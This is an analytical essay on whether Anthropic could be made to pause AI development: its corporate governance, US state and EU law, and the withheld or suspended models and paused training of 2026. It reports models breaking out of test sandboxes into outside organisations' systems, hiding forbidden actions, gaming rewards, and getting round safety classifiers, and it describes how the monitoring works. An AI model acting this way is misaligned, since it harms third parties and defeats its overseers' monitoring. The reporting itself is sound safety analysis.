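While OpenAI's employees were forcing Sam Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer reassured people who feared a board might suddenly remove the chief executive, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes a board would stop him if safeguards were late.

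Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders considerable freedom to pause, because it protects them from shareholders who object. Forcing them to pause against their wishes would require either someone with the power to order it or a law that penalises the company for going ahead.

### Directors may put the mission first

Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law requires them to balance those interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects.

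This makes an expensive pause easier to defend. Under the Delaware statute, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director "interested" for this purpose. But the statute gives a decision to continue the same protection. Directors who read about a late security upgrade, note that a careless rival is two months behind, and vote to keep training have also balanced the three interests.

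Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. Since the listing, the threshold has been $2 million, or about 18,800 shares at the closing price on 30 November. A campaigner with wealthy backers could now buy enough shares to sue, arguing that Anthropic should have paused. The case would still be very hard to win, especially while the company's own assessments rate the risk as low. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot bring such a claim unless they also own enough shares.

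Most shareholders with a grievance would probably have the opposite complaint, that a pause had lost them money. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It also warned that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investor who bought shares after those warnings would struggle to claim that a six-week delay wronged them.

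### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The trustees can advise the company, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy.

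A trustee alarmed by a training run therefore can't order it to stop. The trust could replace its directors with people more likely to stop the run, but they would have the same duty as the rest of the board to balance the three interests, and would have to decide for themselves. The trust's only more direct power is its veto over some Risk Reports, and the board could remove that veto.

The trust also has to keep its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that as of 7 October 2026, before the listing, four of the board's seven seats belonged to the trust, and one of those four was vacant. The six sitting directors were therefore split evenly between the trust's choices and the shareholders', and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break a tie. If the board had divided along those lines over a pause, he would have decided whether to interrupt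 his own plans. The trust could have prevented that by appointing a fourth director.

When Anthropic published its prospectus, the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because a pause would probably begin with a technical dispute, and trustees who can't judge the evidence themselves may hesitate to replace directors over it. Outside evaluators could make them more confident.

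The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has set up a board safety and risk committee made up of two of the trust's directors, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Less encouragingly, it also reports that Anthropic used a Nasdaq exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, which does not have to be fully independent because the trust controls the board.

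### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, and new share issues can't dilute it. A majority of the seven decides how to cast the vote, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

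The share that stops investors from ending a pause the founders want also protects the founders from investors who want one.

Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This seems to be a more visible version of an older check. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no mechanism for this, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

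Overruling the trust would not itself order or end a pause, but it could remove the people trying to impose one. The power to overrule also gives Anthropic's employees a formal role in a conflict like the one at OpenAI, where employees had to threaten to resign. It is less help to employees who want a pause, because Class E shares give them no general vote on training or releases and, on Mowshowitz's reading, they would need the founders' support to overrule anyone.

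The balance should eventually shift towards the trust. The founders' share begins to lapse once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Libnanews, describing the final prospectus, reports that the company takes the share back without payment 450 days later. The trust's share has no expiry date. But all seven founders were still at the company in late 2026, so the shift is unlikely to affect any decision about the next few generations of models.

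### Who could order a pause, and who could reverse it

Today, Amodei can order or end a pause. The board can do the same, and a majority of directors can overrule him. The trust cannot order or end one directly, but it can replace most of the board. The founders can protect Amodei from other shareholders and, with the employees, can apparently overrule the trust.

Suppose the trustees decide in March that a training run should wait for a security upgrade, and Amodei disagrees. They first ask the board to stop the run. If the directors refuse, the trustees have to find replacements, remove the old directors and hope that the new majority orders a halt. If Amodei still refuses, that majority can dismiss him. Meanwhile, the founders can seek employees' support against the trust, and researchers can threaten to leave. Even if the trust wins, the run might well have finished by then.

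In the opposite case, where Amodei wants to pause and investors want him to continue, the investors can sell their shares, complain or bring a weak lawsuit, but they can't make him restart. So Anthropic's structure is good at protecting a pause its leaders want, but it is a slow and untested way to impose one on them, and it depends on four or five part-time trustees being willing to confront the founders.

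### California's SB 53 and the document it enforces

A law could avoid that fight by making it an offence to go ahead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law closest in subject to the policy. It applies most fully to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, how they manage it, or whether they are complying with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

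At October's sales pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would hurt the company much more than the fine.

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally enforceable, but it does not set a level of danger at which the developer has to stop. The consequences of breaking a pause promise therefore depend on which document contains it. If Anthropic had put the old pause commitment in its SB 53 framework, continuing to train without the required safeguards would have been a violation.

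In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Version 2.2 of the policy, which included a duty to pause training, was still in force for the first eight weeks of 2026, but Anthropic had not designated it as its framework under SB 53. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic says that it will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy, and that it does not adopt the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

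The compliance framework covers much of the same ground, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control over them. It also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the framework a weaker alternative to the policy, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". According to thezvi's summary, Amodei replied that the framework and the changes to the policy were necessary for flexibility.

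SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Large developers also have to send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. But a developer can meet the framework requirement by describing a process, without committing to any particular outcome. If Calvin is right about the framework, Anthropic could find that a new model was dangerous, follow every step it had described, and still use the model to develop its successor.

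Anthropic's more specific promises about internal use are voluntary, and the California law does not directly enforce them. They include a 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in AI research.

A reasonable argument for keeping the documents separate is that if every sentence in the policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably reduce it to things the company was certain to do. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. But the company could have copied one narrow promise to pause into the compliance framework and left the rest of the policy voluntary. Anthropic could still have removed that promise later, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

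SB 53's ban on false statements covers what a developer says anywhere about managing catastrophic risk, not just in its compliance framework. Anthropic could violate it by announcing that it had stopped a training run while secretly continuing, even if it made the announcement under its voluntary policy. Continuing openly would break Anthropic's promise but would not involve a false statement about what it was doing.

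The law exempts mistaken statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed the gap in screening contractors' chats when it approved its February 2026 Risk Report, so a prosecutor would have to argue that failing to check was unreasonable.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever they had promised. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban, and the final law instead requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as California's does. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Breaking the voluntary policy's pause promise would again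 not be an offence in itself.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor could catch a safeguard that was switched off and make it harder for a company to overstate its compliance. But if the company's framework contains no duty to pause, an auditor can't find that the company broke one. The audits would help more if Anthropic first made a promise precise enough for an auditor to test.

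These state laws may not last. Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill, since leaked, that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. thezvi thought it was stronger than an earlier federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. He wants regulators to have the power to block models, which would do more to compel a pause than anything in the state laws.

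The European Union already has a version of that power. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with weapons or loss of control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $81 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, which is enough to affect a decision about one launch.

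Anthropic has also signed the EU's code of practice for these models, which comes closer to the old pause commitment than any American rule. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must first take measures, which can include keeping the model off the market. The code is voluntary, and breaking it is not automatically an offence. But signatories rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, so ignoring it would give the Commission a good reason to investigate.

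Each company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them first. The Commission can disagree only after it has learned enough about the model. Its power to restrict or withdraw models also concerns those on the European market. An internal model with no planned sale, such as the Model 2 that Anthropic described in August, would be much harder for the Commission to reach. European law could therefore stop a European launch more easily than a training run in the United States.

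### What Anthropic tells investors and customers

Securities law punishes false statements, so it could make breaking a promise to pause expensive, though it wouldn't make the promise binding. Anthropic can be liable to people who bought shares in its offering if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or an omission that made it misleading. For most claims about the prospectus, those investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but for claims about later statements under the main anti-fraud rule, they must show intent or recklessness.

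A promise is harder to challenge as misleading than a statement of fact. Anthropic could sincerely tell investors that it will pause if its security measures are late, then change its mind a year later. The original statement would not have been false when the company made it, but it would have been misleading if the leaders had already decided to continue or knew of undisclosed plans that made a pause practically impossible.

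The company can also protect itself by warning investors that its plans may change. Federal law shields many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. Courts apply a similar doctrine of their own, which can protect statements in a prospectus. A general warning would not protect a company that described a change as possible when it had already happened. For example, it would be misleading for Anthropic to tell investors it "may" shorten a safety delay that it had already privately cancelled.

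Investors also need to have lost money because of the falsehood. If Anthropic quietly broke a promise to pause and its next model sold well, the share price might rise, and shareholders would have little to sue over. A lawsuit would become likely after a disaster, when the price collapsed and shareholders could argue that the company had misled them about its precautions. The threat of a lawsuit might make executives more careful about what they say, and perhaps about safety, but the lawsuit itself would come too late to keep a particular pause in place.

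Consumer protection law has a similar gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims that would influence a reasonable customer, and state authorities have comparable powers. A bank that bought Claude because Anthropic claimed to screen every conversation for weapons requests would have a plausible complaint if the company knew the screening was off. A customer who expected the 2023 pause commitment to last would have a weaker complaint, because Anthropic always called the policy a living document and published the change.

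That defence has limits, because the FTC has challenged companies that weakened their privacy promises and applied the new terms to data they had already collected. A customer who chose Claude because of a safety promise could try a similar argument, but such a customer has usually not given Anthropic anything that it later treats differently, and can generally switch to another supplier.

Anthropic's present wording makes any of these claims harder to make. If the company firmly stated that it would not train without a named safeguard and then did, the statement would be false. But Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing, and to show that this was a lie, someone would have to prove that its leaders never intended to consider it.

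## Models held back from release, 2022 and 2026

Anthropic has kept a powerful model from the public at least three times. It chose to hold back the first Claude in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order.

| | First Claude | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | About seven months, from summer 2022 to March 2023 | Nine weeks, until a safeguarded successor went on sale | About 18 days |
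| Who decided? | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | The US Commerce Department |
| On what stated ground? | Fear of starting an arms race | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | National security |
| Did the policy require it? | No policy existed | No | No |
| What did it cost? | A chance to be first with a popular chatbot | Part of a lead of several months | Some sales of a new model |

### The first Claude

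In summer 2022, Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, the company had just finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

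Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had worried that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave the company too little time. As NDTV summarises his argument, other companies might have felt pressure to launch their own models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". That report appeared the day after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, when a story about costly restraint was especially useful to the company.

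Some older evidence supports him. In April 2022, Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, so the company was working on conversational models well before ChatGPT. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. The essay dates the training a little earlier than TIME does, but both accounts describe the delay as deliberate. The essay also shows that competitors' releases affected Anthropic's decisions before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy.

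These explanations were all given after ChatGPT's success, and other reasons may have contributed. The model may not have been ready for the public, as Anthropic spent some months testing it with a few partner companies before the March release. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve a popular chatbot, since it announced a cloud partnership with Google only in February 2023. It also had no clear commercial plan to delay. Amodei told Fortune that when the company began, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money".

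Fear of starting a race can explain Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude only until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI started one by releasing ChatGPT. Testing, product work or a shortage of chips seem better explanations for the remaining three and a half months. The benefit of the delay is also uncertain. It may have postponed the race by a few months, or by less if people at OpenAI had already heard what Claude could do.

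Holding back the model in 2022 was probably expensive in hindsight, but Anthropic had almost no revenue to lose, and nobody could be sure that a chatbot would attract so many users so quickly. An unknown start-up might not have matched ChatGPT's success anyway. The episode does show that Amodei was willing to hold back a model before any policy required it. But he was then running a small research company without large customers or long-term chip contracts, so his decision is a poor guide to what he would do now.

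### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. It was also the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The simulated network had weak security, so this result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended one.

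Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people not committed to using them safely. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before that happened.

The policy did not require the restriction, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It assessed the model under the policy for known weapons, new weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated research, but not cyberattacks, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The older version 2.2 would not have required the restriction on cyber grounds either, because it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but required no safeguards for them.

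The omission looks like a gap in the policy, which Anthropic's leaders filled with their own judgement. The policy covers only the very worst outcomes, and most cyberattacks are far less serious. But Anthropic later estimated that a major attack on the software of most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, which is close to the destabilisation of global systems that the policy is meant to address.

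The old policy might have caused more difficulty over automated research. Anthropic found that its models' scores were improving at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it split the data. It attributed the gains it could identify to human research, mainly because the people involved said AI had not helped much. Anthropic admitted that these accounts were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

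Such doubt would have counted towards requiring stronger safeguards under version 2.2, but not under version 3. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect, and already had signs from training that the model would be very capable. The looser rule took effect just as the stricter one would have become harder to satisfy, though this doesn't show that the model prompted the rewrite.

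### From selected partners to two versions

Access began with Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Their terms limited them to cybersecurity work, which Anthropic monitored for misuse. Anthropic did not automatically block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a system often needs to do what an attacker would do.

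On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also says that a general release would need strong safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first widespread release from this more powerful class of models. The safeguards were presumably close to finished on 2 June, though the company's readers would not have guessed this. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Anthropic attributes this kind of "forcing function" to its policy, but here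 the wish to sell a model had the same effect without a clause requiring the work.

Fable 5 and a restricted model, Mythos 5, have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains that they differ in their safeguards. With Fable, a small program checks the model's internal activity during every exchange for signs of a cyberattack. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, and the two together determine whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. Separate classifiers handle requests about advanced biology the same way. Anthropic gave vetted Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards.

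Anthropic tested the arrangement on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 stages, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so an attacker might get some help before the block.

Anthropic launched Fable sooner by starting with broad classifiers and leaving it until later to make them more precise. The classifiers would block many harmless requests from customers, but that seems better than letting more harmful ones through.

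These safeguards also went beyond what Anthropic's rules required. In its compliance framework, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers for cyber risk and said it had "chosen" to add protections. The biology decision was closer. In one exercise, Anthropic gave six small teams 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease with the model's help. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three with specialists. Anthropic restricted the model's biology abilities even though it judged that the model fell short of the policy's threshold for new weapons, a judgement it called much less clear than for earlier models.

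### What the Mythos restriction cost

In October 2026, Amodei included the Mythos delay in a list of Anthropic's sacrifices. In the reply that thezvi reproduced, he wrote that it would have been "much more economically rational" to release the model to everyone, and that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months. He counted from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June, which is about 15 weeks. Anthropic would have needed some of that time for testing even without a restriction, so the nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release are a fairer measure of the extra delay.

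Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, when nearly all of the delay occurred. The delay cost Anthropic whatever additional growth a general release would have brought, which outsiders can't measure.

Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait. It was already short of computing capacity, and Mythos Preview was probably expensive to run. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Fable's prices were $10 and $50, according to *Behold Mythos!*. If Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it might have had to ration access. That would make waiting a smaller sacrifice, but it would not mean the safety reason was insincere.

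Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a commercial loss to prevent harm. The danger was specific, and partners could use the delay to repair flaws. Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it could wait nine weeks with little fear of losing customers to an equivalent product. If a rival had already been selling an equivalent model without safeguards, the marginal risk argument would have favoured a release, and the leaders might well have decided differently.

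### The government order against Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

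Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Older Claude models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its largest shareholders. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor finding because many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic did this testing itself, in its own defence, but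 if the results are accurate, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding and said the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process based on technical facts. Its objection has some force, because the order distinguished between users by nationality rather than by what they were doing. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American attacker could have kept using the bypass.

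The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, but it did not promise to wait for the officials' approval.

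The financial loss was probably modest. Anthropic's reported growth implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or roughly $2.3 billion for an average 18 days. Fable could have brought in only part of that, because it was new and Anthropic kept selling its other models. The suspension also gave competitors almost three weeks to catch up.

This is the only one of the three cases in which Anthropic stopped when its leaders wanted to continue. The pressure came from a government and the policy played no part, so the case is not evidence of the company's self-restraint. The suspension shows that withdrawal is practical, because Anthropic shut off a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people and still held a record share sale five months later. If its leaders ever decline to withdraw a dangerous model, they will find it hard to argue that withdrawal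 is impractical.

### What withholding a model leaves untouched

Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. In an internal survey, technical staff estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive with the model as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought this less than doubled its research progress. Even so, its researchers had a model that its competitors lacked. The restriction may have reduced Anthropic's lead in products without reducing its lead in research.

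The model itself could also commit sabotage during internal use. In its separate assessment of the model's alignment risk, Anthropic judged this danger very low, but higher than for earlier models. Staff had seen models, in rare cases, take actions they were clearly not allowed to take and, in even rarer cases, apparently hide what they had done.

As a precaution against this, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before it made an early version widely available to staff. The review did restrict internal use, but for one day, compared with nine weeks for the public.

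Theft also remains a risk. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this.

The restriction also did not slow the development of new models. Between the April announcement and the June release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and finished Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at most of the cyberattack tests. By the time the public got a safeguarded model of this class, Anthropic had a version without safeguards internally that was stronger than Mythos Preview, the model that had caused the alarm. Anthropic likewise kept Claude for its own research during the 2022 delay.

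Restricted customers can also pay. Checking a large program might take 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens, which would cost a partner $3,750 at Mythos Preview's prices, compared with $1,500 at Fable's. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage at first, so the early income was probably small, and the higher price need not mean a higher profit if the model costs more to run. But the partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, several of which also supply Anthropic with chips or capital. The partners got the new model in April, while smaller businesses and individual subscribers had to wait until June.

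## Training and testing paused or delayed in 2026

Holding back Mythos Preview did not slow Anthropic's work on its next models, but the company interrupted that work later in 2026. In the summer it halted some tests and some training after its models broke into other organisations' computers, and in the autumn it delayed pretraining its next model. These interruptions are the closest it has come to the kind of stop the original policy described, so it matters whether the policy played any part in them.

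### The July breaches

Developers test whether a model can hack by giving it a practice target inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Outside partners build and run some of these tests for Anthropic. On 30 July, the company disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three outside organisations during such tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six, four of which involved the same organisation.

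The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. A partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) gives an example from the share prospectus, in which an early version of one model kept working on a task that had no solution, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on another organisation's system. The model then collected more login details, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data.

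On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the model had internet access by design.

Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken longer to search its own records and find the breaches.

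### What stopped and what carried on

Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post dated 31 August 2026. Some of the halts affected reinforcement learning, which takes place in "environments", or practice tasks with a way of scoring the result. For example, an environment might give the model a broken program and reward it when the program works.

| Activity, all on unreleased models | What Anthropic did | Position on 31 August |
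|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests run by outside partners | Paused them after the incidents | Resumed, under new rules for partners |
| Anthropic's own cyber tests | Paused them briefly | Resumed, with more monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Paused them for several weeks | Most training resumed; some environments still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier |

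Anthropic reported no halt to pretraining, lower-risk reinforcement learning or sales. Nolan (2026) wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, which makes the halt sound wider than it was. Axios' headline, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), is more accurate.

Before restarting its own cyber tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also set rules for its partners, who should check that every task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Partners should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox first, under close supervision and without internet access.

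Pausing tests removes the danger that the tests themselves create, but the company and its partners then learn less about what an unreleased model can do. A pause slows development only if the company won't go ahead without the results. Anthropic's products showed no obvious delay; Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September.

The case that the training pause reduced risk is stronger, because Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had helped cause the July breaches. A model that can score well by cheating may learn to prioritise the score over the task. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.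 This is decent evidence that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they were the only cause of the breaches.

### Slowdowns before anyone was watching

The August post also describes interruptions from earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. The model had been addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic restored a copy saved before this behavior appeared and changed the training environments.

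By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because that could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated those only after they were fixed. The freeze applied to changes, so training on existing environments may have continued.

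That same month, the security team began a company-wide effort that, where necessary, took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

These episodes count in Anthropic's favour because no public scandal forced them. They also resemble the old pause commitment on a smaller scale, with a named problem, a halt and a test for ending it. But they did not prevent the July breaches. The security effort largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

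### Who ordered the summer pauses

Anthropic writes "we paused" throughout its August post. It does not name the person or committee that decided to halt the tests and the training, and does not cite any clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

No clause obviously applied. Version 3.4 requires delays only when there is a highly capable model and a stated position of competitors, and Anthropic had declared neither. Version 2.2 would probably not have required a halt either, because its requirement to pause training depended on whether the model's weights were secure against theft, and nobody had stolen any. Version 1.0 comes closer, since its containment measures covered a model escaping during internal use. But these models were in partners' test environments, and Anthropic points out that they did not need to break out of anything.

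Any policy of this type can fail if tests miss the danger. In a follow-up on the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A rule that stops training when a test reveals a danger would not have applied, because the tests had revealed too little. Anthropic has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. It still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify before release.

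The policy influenced what Anthropic published. The August Risk Report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk, citing the recent incidents, and Anthropic promised to say more about its defences in the next report. The policy requires such reporting, which is useful to outsiders, but the summer pauses were discretionary as far as the public record shows.

### OpenAI stopped some work too

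OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, as Nolan reported. It also halted many training and testing jobs for its Astra model until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that a "significant number" of these jobs were still on hold, and that it would move safety and alignment work first. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU.

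OpenAI is not subject to Anthropic's policy, yet it reacted to a similar incident in a similar way within weeks. That suggests the incidents were the main reason both companies acted. Self-interest may also have contributed, since a company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and investigations.

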